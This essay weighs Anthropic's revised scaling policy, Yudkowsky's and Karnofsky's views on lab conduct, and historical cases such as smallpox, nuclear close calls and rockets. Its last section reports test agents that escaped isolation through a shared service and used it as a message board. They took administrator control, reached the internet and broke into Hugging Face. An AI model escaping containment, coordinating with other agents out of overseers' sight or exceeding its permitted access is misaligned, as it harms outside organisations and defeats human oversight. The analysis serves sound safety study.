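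According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. Under either policy, a reckless competitor frees Anthropic from its stricter obligations. The old policy would have required Anthropic to announce that it was making an exception, whereas the new one lets it proceed without an exception and explain itself in a report.

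### Reporting the gap

The Risk Report is therefore meant to serve much of the purpose that the promise to pause used to serve. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold in the table and, where relevant, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must then say whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

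Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it believes the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk and partly defends its own work by citing that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', say how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it.

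These duties matter because the argument from background risk is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need only one model that will help, so if a rival already sells one, another adds little danger. But each lab that builds a powerful and possibly misaligned model creates a separate chance of takeover. Suppose four labs each run an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. With only three labs, it would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The fourth lab therefore adds about seven percentage points, not much less than the ten it would add if it were the only lab.

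A report's reliability also depends on who checks it. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or if the Trust requests a review, a power it gained in April. GovAI warns that, in the meantime, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The July revision also narrowed guaranteed access to the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic has security reasons for this, and it still shows the others a nearly complete version. But employees are among the few people who can tell whether a report matches what the company does.

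### Conceding the standard and carrying on

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic concedes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that taking part and trying to steer the technology is better than abstaining. It says it still takes full responsibility for what it does.

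Yudkowsky would probably agree with much of that passage but disagree about what follows from it. He sees the gap between that civilization and ours as a reason not to build the technology.

Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would leave the race to less careful companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) predicts that in that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". The defence therefore depends on a forecast, and on the assumption that Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful. Amodei says a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practices, but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

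Karnofsky adds a reason to doubt that a pause would convince others of the danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the danger was low. Over nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He thinks most people would accuse a company of crying wolf if it stopped all development on evidence like that. He doesn't rule out that pausing to sound the alarm could be the best option in some situation, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

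GovAI started with a rather negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more positive one. It considers three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept its promise and paused, which by its own account would have cost it the ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim its models added little risk whether or not they did. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

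So the concession is candid, but it can still work as an excuse, since any lab can say that a better world would behave differently, and saying so requires nothing of the lab. One test is whether Anthropic has failed to do things that don't depend on its competitors. GovAI suggests that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Neither would have reduced its lead much. Although the state of civilization explains why Anthropic can't defend itself against every intelligence agency, the race didn't stop anyone there from noticing the gap in its filters against biological weapons sooner.

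It would also help to know what would make Anthropic stop. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. Mowshowitz also calls the safety practices that Anthropic is leading others towards "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals that copy Anthropic will improve but still fall short, while the competition brings the danger closer.

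### People who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz's complaint about the rewrite itself is mainly about trust. In his April 2026 post, he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments, which he says shows more integrity than quietly breaking them later. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that having a good reason doesn't remove the consequences.

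Part of his evidence comes from old conversations. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to him, some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Many people who heard such things had been wondering whether to work for Anthropic or whether to criticize those who did. Habryka believes the company gained a great deal from reassuring them.

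The other side disputes little of this. Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He notes that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he regrets that people came to treat it as sacred. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That may be true of his exact words, but someone deciding where to work would have found little reassurance in lines that the company could move once it reached them.

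The critics generally don't want Anthropic to return to the old policy either. Habryka thinks the policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that abandoning it was right. He would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but says that stopping because of the old policy would be "weird". Mowshowitz reports that essentially nobody thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it said it would, if the pause makes no sense.

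The damage matters most for the right-hand column of Anthropic's table, because an industry-wide slowdown would require companies and governments to believe one another's promises, including those that would be expensive to keep. Anthropic has made its own promises less believable, and Mowshowitz says this wasn't the first time. Many people had understood from conversations with its employees that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they were told it had never made such a promise.

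Karnofsky answers that waiting would have been worse. If Anthropic had kept the old wording until it was about to constrain the company, and then invoked the escape clause, other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also says that Anthropic's message to regulators, that companies won't take the most burdensome precautions alone, is true. He is probably right on both points, but neither explains why employees were still telling people something different while the old policy was in force, and people relied on what those employees said.

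Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep going almost regardless of the risk, but promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period when doing so significantly hurt the company.

### Plans for different levels of political will

If a lab can excuse its conduct by saying that it can't act alone, someone has to decide how much its circumstances excuse. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, offers a way to do this in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes four levels of political will to deal with the danger, and thinks the best plan depends on which level exists.

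Plan A requires enough political will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the AI race. The world could then spread the arrival of very powerful AI over about ten years and invest heavily in safety and security. Plan B requires the US government to make a longer lead for American companies one of its top national security priorities, though not necessarily out of concern about misalignment. That would free one to three years for safety work.

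Under Plan C, governments make little difference, but the leading company has a lead of perhaps two to nine months over less careful ones and is willing to spend much of it on safety. Under Plan D, the leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously in practice, but it employs 10 to 30 people who do, and they can use about 3 per cent of its computing power to work on the problem.

One of the restraints Anthropic announced in November can show how the plans change a verdict. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision, and calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The table compares the six weeks with the time each plan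 would provide.

| Plan | Time available for safety | Six weeks as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | About 1% |
| B | 1 to 3 years | About 4 to 12% |
| C | 2 to 9 months | About 15 to 70% |
| D | Little beyond what a few employees can arrange | Perhaps more than all of it |

Under Plan A, the six-week delay would rate poorly, because other countries and companies would have agreed to wait for safety research to catch up. A lab that offered only six weeks would be asking for special treatment. Under Plan B, it would be a modest contribution, since a lab could take much longer without losing its place. Under Plan C, it would be a serious sacrifice, especially if the lab's lead was short. Under Plan D, it would be extraordinary, because the few employees who worry about misalignment couldn't have ordered it. Anthropic's management did order it, which is some evidence that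 the company is better than Plan D assumes.

Everything else about the decision is the same in every row, including how much safer the six weeks make the model. A good mark under Plan C therefore means that the lab used a large part of the little time it had, not that the model is safe.

The defence of carrying on depends partly on whether Anthropic has a lead. Plan C assumes a careful company with a lead it can use to slow down. If a careless rival is level with Anthropic, a six-week delay may put the rival in front. Whether the delay is justified then depends on whether the rival would do more harm in front than Anthropic would do good with the extra time. Anthropic can't claim that its rivals are too close for it to slow down and also take full credit for using a lead to do so.

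### Labs help to create political will

Greenblatt's plans are meant for deciding what to do at a given level of will. They work less well for grading labs, because the labs help determine that level. A company that lobbied against regulation and told everyone that a slowdown was impossible would make Plan D more likely, and would then earn a high grade for any small precaution it took.

Anthropic's rewrite may have had a little of this effect, whatever Anthropic intended. Mowshowitz argues that endorsing "race logic and the impossibility of cooperation" makes other people less willing to make sacrifices for safety. GovAI worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own promises, but not copy its reports. It also observed that if the real obstacle is collective action, by its own logic Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Karnofsky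 thought regulators might either dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk or decide that they couldn't leave safety to the companies. He didn't claim to know which was more likely.

People at Anthropic have also misjudged political will. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said of the original approach that "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". They were too hopeful in 2023, but the pessimism of February 2026 may also have gone too far. That September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, though Mowshowitz says neither has fully done so. Amodei notes that a White House accord with the industry then recommended similar steps. By November he was proposing legislation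 with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic contributed to this, since incidents at OpenAI and public alarm also played a part. A voluntary accord is also much weaker than a law. But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it treated the political climate as fixed, and seven months later it was trying to change that climate.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which are two different claims. Whether a pause is feasible depends on what other people will accept, so a lab can fairly cite infeasibility as a constraint. Calling a pause undesirable is arguing against it, and when a famous chief executive does that, a pause becomes less feasible. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would, then a lack of political will is holding Anthropic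 back. Otherwise, the company is following its own preference and should defend that preference without blaming the world's failure to coordinate.

A fairer scheme would judge a lab both on what it does at the current level of political will and on how it changes that level. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40 per cent if political will stays low and 20 per cent if it becomes high, and the chance of high will is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 38 per cent. A lab develops a safeguard that lowers the risk in the low-will case to 39 per cent, reducing the overall risk to 37.1 per cent. But its lobbyists also cut the chance of high will to 5 per cent. This raises the overall risk to 38.05 per cent, slightly higher than if the lab had done nothing.

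Nobody can measure these effects that exactly, but some of the evidence is public, including the bills a company supports or opposes and what its leaders tell legislators. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to describe its advocacy when it relies on other companies' risks to justify its own. Anthropic could include the same description in every Risk Report, even when it judges the overall risk to be low.

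## What past dangerous projects show about conduct and outcome

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both expect the labs to behave badly at least some of the time, so another example of bad behaviour does little to show which of them is right. Suppose a pessimist had put the chance of careless labs at 95 per cent and an optimist at 90. Someone who trusted both equally and then saw careless labs should favour the pessimist by only about 51 to 49. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagree about how often such carelessness ends in disaster.

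Years without a takeover also don't settle how likely humanity is to succeed after poor conduct. Suppose the pessimist puts that chance at 1 per cent and the optimist puts it at 30 per cent. Both think today's AI is too weak to take over, so both expect no takeover for now, despite the labs' mistakes. If the pessimist puts the risk of an early catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and the optimist puts it at 0.01 per cent, five years without one would raise an undecided person's confidence in the optimist from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent.

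The arrival of AI that could take over would be far more informative. If humanity handled it badly and still avoided a takeover, the same person should become about 97 per cent confident that the optimist is right. A takeover, which they might not survive, would make them only 59 per cent confident in the pessimist, because the optimist also thought a takeover was more likely than not.

Because the best evidence would come too late to use, people argue from older projects whose results are known. Karnofsky mentions the eradication of smallpox, recent advances in solar power (which he guesses owe a lot to subsidies), and the fact that nobody has set off a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945. Yudkowsky compares alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, "but worse". Each list is a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict how a new one will go. Neither claims that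 poor conduct is equally dangerous everywhere, so most of the argument is about which cases resemble AI.

### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox began with poor prospects. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) lists four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria. All four had failed, and the malaria campaign had cost more than $2.5 billion. In 1966 the assembly that governs the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a ten-year smallpox plan by 60 votes, two more than it needed. The WHO's director-general expected the plan to fail. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications about the campaign, reports that he wanted an American in charge so that people would blame the Americans and not the WHO. The job went to D. A. Henderson of the US Centers for Disease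 Control.

Henderson estimates that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccines meant for the programme in 1967 were seriously substandard. By Cohen's figures, 69 per cent of batches failed that year.

The strategy was wrong too. The WHO told countries to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of their people against smallpox, which worked in some places and failed in others. A 1969 survey in Central Java found that vaccinators had reached more than 95 per cent of 23 million people. Yet over 1,700 people there caught the disease that year, nearly all of whom the vaccinators had missed. A WHO committee responded by raising the target to 100 per cent. Vaccinators who wanted high scores revaccinated easy groups, such as schoolchildren.

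A vaccine shortage led to a better strategy against smallpox. In December 1966, the American epidemiologist William Foege confirmed an outbreak in a remote part of eastern Nigeria, then learned that he would get no more supplies, according to Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*. Lane describes how Foege asked missionaries in the region to use what little vaccine they had on people in close contact with the sick. This grew into surveillance and containment, in which teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. In *Confronting emerging infections*, Foege (1998) admits that "we didn't know how to eradicate smallpox" at the start. The West and Central African programme changed its strategy a year and a half in and still finished on time and under budget.

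People did not behave particularly well either. Staff flew to outbreaks without the WHO's permission, and Henderson quietly went around its regional offices. He had some reason to, as one office took five months to pass on Uganda's emergency request for vaccine. In Bangladesh some teams chased people who ran away, and broke down doors to vaccinate those who hid. Officials in Somalia concealed cases until they became epidemics. But on 26 October 1977 health workers found the last natural case of smallpox, in the Somali town of Merka. Henderson thought success in many countries "often hung by a thread", and that the effort might have failed if it had begun a year earlier or later.

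This is close to what Karnofsky means by success without dignity. But the campaign was very good at finding out whether it was working. Bolivia had an inspector for every eight to twelve vaccinators. Evaluators in West and Central Africa went to markets to look for vaccination scars. In India, 130,000 health workers searched villages and later individual houses, and at first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than eighteen months after the first search. Laboratories also improved the vaccine, and Cohen reports that 96 per cent of batches passed in 1976.

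Conduct also helped to explain which countries did badly. Cohen quotes an evaluation that associated the failure of programmes in India, Pakistan, Argentina, Iran and Ghana above all with inadequate supervision and assessment. This part of the history supports the adequacy standard. The campaign could survive bad vaccine, a bad plan and a hostile bureaucracy because people kept checking the results and changing what they did.

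Foege's own lesson is that people can't wait to act until they know everything. Smallpox was already killing people, so more died with every year of delay. His advice applies well to safeguards against dangerous AI but less well to building the AI, because the danger of a takeover doesn't exist until somebody builds it. Still, a delay would deprive people of whatever good the AI might have done.

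### Counting only the successes

Karnofsky may well be right that most successful ventures look like dumpster fires from up close, but the labs' critics want to know how often dumpster fires succeed, and that rate can be low even if he is right. In a hypothetical set of 100 ambitious projects, 90 are a mess and ten are well run. If 18 of the messy projects and five of the well-run ones succeed, 78 per cent of the successes are messy. But a messy project had only a 20 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent for a well-run one.

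This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that succeeded. People remember the smallpox campaign because it worked, but four earlier eradication campaigns failed, so the record is one success in five. Foege complains that the pessimists about smallpox "were not just wrong" but harmful, because they diverted attention and made funders doubt. That may be true, but those who were equally pessimistic about hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria were right each time. Henderson himself later became a pessimist. In 1980, three months after smallpox was officially declared gone, he and a colleague told a meeting on what to eradicate next that they saw no suitable disease. Neither was invited to the later meetings.

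Cohen points out another bias in the evidence. Most of the published accounts come from directors in the United States and Europe, who tend to describe their rule-breaking as resourcefulness. Directors who had broken the same rules in a failed campaign probably couldn't have described it that way.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. A drunk driver's safe arrival home doesn't show that he was sober enough to drive. Similarly, if a lab releases a model with weak safeguards and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have been good enough, or nobody may have tested them very hard.

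Outcome bias can also make people judge failed projects too harshly. The malaria campaign had 500 to 600 internationally recruited specialists and paid its national staff better than other health workers, so it attracted some of the best people. Henderson later criticized it for running the same operation everywhere, regardless of local conditions. But malaria is also harder to eradicate than smallpox, so the campaign might have failed no matter who ran it. Smallpox workers had a highly protective, long-lasting vaccine, while malaria workers had to repeatedly apply insecticides and other imperfect tools.

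A bigger difficulty for Karnofsky is that failure in these projects isn't catastrophic. When the malaria campaign failed, people still had the disease they had before. A badly designed solar subsidy wastes money. Poor conduct in such work can prevent a benefit, but it has few ways to cause irreversible harm, so we couldn't estimate how often poor conduct ends the world even from a perfect count of failed health campaigns and subsidies. Nuclear weapons are the most useful case on Karnofsky's list for that question.

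### Nuclear weapons

Two theories make different predictions about organizations that handle very dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that they can avoid nearly all serious accidents with the right methods. *High reliability organizations* (2019) gives the main ones, which include backup systems, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. Normal accident theory, which began with the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however hard people try, in a system where many parts interact in unexpected ways and one failure quickly leads to others.

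The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. In formerly classified archives he found, according to his publisher, a hidden history of frightening "close calls", although the arsenal's safety record had looked excellent and seemed to support high reliability theory. *The limits of safety* concludes that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that a serious accident would eventually occur unless the United States radically changed how it kept its weapons.

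*Limits of safety*, a short conference summary of Sagan's research, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices in a complex organization often share a hidden weakness, so one cause can disable several at once. The parts depend on each other so closely that when one fails, others soon follow. And people in the organization have their own interests, which limit what they learn from accidents and near misses. The last reason is a particular problem for high reliability theory, because an organization can't learn from a near miss that its staff have covered up. Sagan also expected countries new to nuclear weapons to run even greater risks than the United States.

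Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, likewise doubt that the findings of high reliability researchers are much use for complex, high-risk systems. They accept that organizational factors play a part in almost all accidents, but want engineers to treat safety as a property of the whole system.

Sagan's findings support Yudkowsky's argument about conduct. An organization with plenty of money, military discipline and strong reasons to fear a mistake was still far from safe. But nobody has yet started a nuclear war by accident, which supports Karnofsky's argument about outcomes. Optimists and pessimists can disagree about whether safeguards or luck kept each near miss from becoming a disaster.

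One of the best-known close calls shows how hard it is to separate conduct from outcome. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. According to Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*, two of the senior officers on board thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced and went home. The Soviet navy deserves some credit, because its officers could not fire over Arkhipov's objection. But no procedure guaranteed that the officer with the veto would stay calm when the other two panicked. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the crisis to "plain dumb luck".

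In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) defines nuclear luck, which he says policy and military leaders have long acknowledged but scholars have failed to account for. He connects it with the limits of what people can know and control about a catastrophe like nuclear war. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence that people can control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and examines three ways people have failed to learn from past crises. One rough way to apply the idea is to ask whether people had put the thing that stopped an accident there for that purpose, because they can rely on such a safeguard again but not on the wind happening to blow the right way.

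A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. For simplicity, the table uses the same chance of nuclear war for every year.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of no war in the 81 years since 1945 | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war make an annual risk of 5 per cent hard to believe. But they favour a risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, so both Sagan and a confident general could have expected this record. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, a nuclear war within a century is more likely than not.

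Survivorship bias makes past outcomes even weaker evidence of how large the risk was. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find that no such war had happened, however likely it had been. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so its absence is still some evidence about the risk, though people disagree about how much to discount such evidence. An AI takeover could come much closer to leaving no survivors, so the absence of one would be weaker evidence.

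Another explanation for the long peace, which Nautilus also raises, is that neither side could gain by starting a war. If so, careless organizations survived partly because nobody in charge wanted the disaster. The labs' leaders presumably don't want an AI takeover either. But deterrence mostly prevents deliberate attacks rather than accidents, and in a takeover the AI itself would want the result.

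### Rockets and computer security

Yudkowsky's comparison with rockets has the advantage that people have counted the failures. The space-industry database behind Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025) covers the early flights of new rockets since 2010:

| Flight | Rockets | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% |
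| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% |

A count of earlier rockets gives nearly the same result. After SpaceX's Falcon 1 crashed on its first flight in 2006, The Space Review published a list of first orbital attempts by rocket families. It included 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44 per cent. A reply in the same publication objected that the pioneers of the Space Age had not known how to build a rocket and that "we should have learned something since then". The objection was reasonable, but the newer rockets haven't done any better on their first flights. The two counts define a new rocket differently, so the close match may be a coincidence.

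Rocket builders lose nearly half of their new rockets on the first flight, even though they understand the physics, can test many parts on the ground, and aren't especially careless. If AI had a similar failure rate and humanity had only one attempt, even a competent lab would be taking an appalling risk.

But a 45 per cent failure rate is far below 99 per cent, so rockets alone don't justify near-certainty of failure. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on them alone. He thinks AI is harder because nobody has done anything like it, some of the forces involved work against the builder, and people can't fully test for those forces before they meet them. His rule of thumb is that in a complicated and untested field, a plan that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50 per cent chance in practice, and a plan that seems to have a 40 per cent chance has none. The first half of this rule fits the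 rocket figures fairly well if the builders were confident, but some were not. After Isar Aerospace's rocket Spectrum fell into the sea about thirty seconds into its flight in March 2025, the company's chief executive said the launch had met all its expectations and was "a great success".

He had a point, because rocket companies learn from failed launches. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which forecasts the reliability of American national security launches, calls this "reliability growth", meaning that engineers find and correct defects over successive flights. Experience with a family of rockets is one of the most important predictors of success. Of the 11 small rockets in the corporation's count, four failed on their first flight.

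Part of the improvement in Seradata's figures is again survivorship bias, because companies that give up after a crash don't appear in the later rows. Of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight, five had not flown again when Seradata published the figures, though one of those, Spectrum, had crashed only the day before. Eight of the 13 that flew again succeeded. That is slightly better than the 55 per cent success rate for first flights, which suggests that people learned something from the crashes, but the numbers are small.

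Computer security is harder to score. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky's character Amber doubts that security needs to be a separate subject from ordinary good programming. Another character, Coral, thinks it does, especially for software that connects to the internet or controls money, because attackers deliberately search for the fault that lets them in, while accidents expose faults at random. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral adds that someone building a simple system can look up the usual defences and use existing software, but the builders of something very novel have to invent their own best practices.

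Engineers developed those usual defences largely by trial and error, fixing holes after attackers broke into earlier systems. This history supports Yudkowsky's view that first designs are full of holes. It gives much less support to the view that a hole is fatal, because most companies survive a break-in.

The security examples people remember are also a biased sample, though here the bias makes sloppy systems seem to fail more often than they do. Successful break-ins make the news, and researchers earn money and a reputation by finding flaws. Nobody reports on a sloppy system that ran for ten years without a break-in. Without a count of those systems, we can't calculate a failure rate for security to compare with the one for rockets.

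### Whether people can see an error in time

Comparing smallpox with malaria suggests choosing a reference class by how visible a project's failures are, rather than by how similar the projects seem. Smallpox was easy to see. In Indonesia, a health worker could show schoolchildren a picture of a child with the rash and learn which houses had the disease, because children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that was going on in their villages. Very few people carried smallpox without symptoms, so when a strategy failed, new cases soon showed where it had failed. Many people carry malaria without feeling ill, so a campaign can miss them while its reports look excellent.

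Errors also have to be correctable. A rocket company can build another rocket, and a WHO team that had missed a village could go back. Even a mistake made after smallpox had been eradicated did not bring the disease back. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, where a university group was still growing pox viruses for research. Mortimer (2018) calls the laboratory inadequate. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* records that Janet Parker, a photographer at the medical school, caught smallpox and died, and that her mother caught it and recovered. Nobody is known to have caught it since. Mortimer warns scientists that personal involvement in a field can cloud their judgement about its safety.

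A hypothetical example shows how much a project's safety can depend on correcting mistakes. Suppose a project's staff make 20 serious mistakes, and each uncorrected mistake has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If they correct 18, the project has an 81 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (0.9²). If they correct only ten, the chance is 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). A project that makes only ten mistakes but corrects none of them also has a 35 per cent chance. Under the adequacy standard, a lab gets credit for making few mistakes, but a lab that makes many and corrects nearly all of them could be safer.

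Nuclear weapons are the closest match for AI takeover in this respect. A large enough mistake would have been irreversible, and the people who saw smaller mistakes often had reasons to hide them. Unfortunately, this is also the case where we can infer the least from a good result about whether the conduct was good enough. Smallpox eradication and solar power show more clearly how a messy project can succeed, but only in work where people could keep trying.

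Yudkowsky thinks AI combines the worst features of these cases, with hidden errors and no second try. On this view, a lab is like a rocket company that puts everyone on the first flight of a rocket with a fault no ground test can reveal. The long record of people muddling through would then be irrelevant, since they did so by making mistakes and fixing them.

Karnofsky answers that the dangerous attempt won't be the first, because he expects systems of roughly human ability to come before it. The course he expects is closer to the smallpox campaign, which started badly, changed its plan and had enough time to finish. That course depends on labs being able to see their errors. If these systems can hide their flaws, a lab could pass its own checks year after year, as a malaria campaign can, and learn very little.

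Researchers can get some evidence on this before any takeover by deliberately giving a model a hidden bad aim and seeing whether another team finds it without knowing where to look. If such teams usually succeeded, and kept succeeding as models improved, Karnofsky's comparison with smallpox would become more convincing. If they usually failed, a lab's clean record would be little evidence that its models had no hidden bad aims.

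## What the labs' conduct up to 2026 shows

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and both stopped some of their work in response. Their responses can now be compared with what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each wrote years earlier about how people might react to a warning about dangerous AI.

### Two forecasts

In his 2022 post on dignity, Yudkowsky predicted that somebody studying the inside of a neural network would find signs that the system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would carry on because the evidence was uncertain, rivals were close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the system really were planning deception. The warning sign would soon disappear. Yudkowsky didn't say how, but presumably further training would remove it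 without fixing the cause.

Karnofsky's 2023 forecast describes one of the ways he thought success could follow poor conduct. A decisive demonstration of danger could help persuade governments to set standards for AI and monitor whether companies meet them. He called this plausible rather than likely, and had in mind a time when AIs of roughly human ability could help make the case.

Neither man said exactly what would prove him right or wrong. The table gives one fairly strict way to score them.

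| Forecast | Hit | Miss | Too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers will go on, and the warning will fade | Managers learn that a system may be deceiving people, keep developing it, and the sign disappears although nobody has found the cause | Managers stop the system until someone has found the cause and shown that the repair works | No warning of this kind has reached managers |
| A decisive demonstration could bring standards and monitoring | Governments accept that the danger is real and impose binding standards, which outsiders can check without a lab's permission | Governments accept that the danger is real but impose nothing of the kind within a year or two | People still dispute what the demonstration proved, or governments are still deciding |

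A single miss would count for less against Karnofsky, because he claimed only that the thing could happen.

### Three warnings before the breach

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to contain them. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

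OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, traces the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach some files it needed and tried to get to the internet through a shared service that supplied software. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time, but OpenAI does not describe any halt in response.

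On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the vendor and put a rebuilt version online. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code.

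The June decision is the closest recorded case to the scene Yudkowsky imagined, since people saw a warning, considered stopping and went on. But the managers in his scene understood the warning and had excuses for ignoring it. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response apparently didn't know about the message board in early July, or why it mattered. This was a more ordinary failure, because the people who saw the problem didn't get word to the people in charge.

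The July repair is closer to the other half of his forecast. Responders closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for a way out, so the sign of trouble vanished for only about a day. OpenAI adds that the agents that built the next message board came from a research model it had trained while the earlier board was available. Training may therefore have strengthened this tendency.

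Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

### What the agents were doing

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

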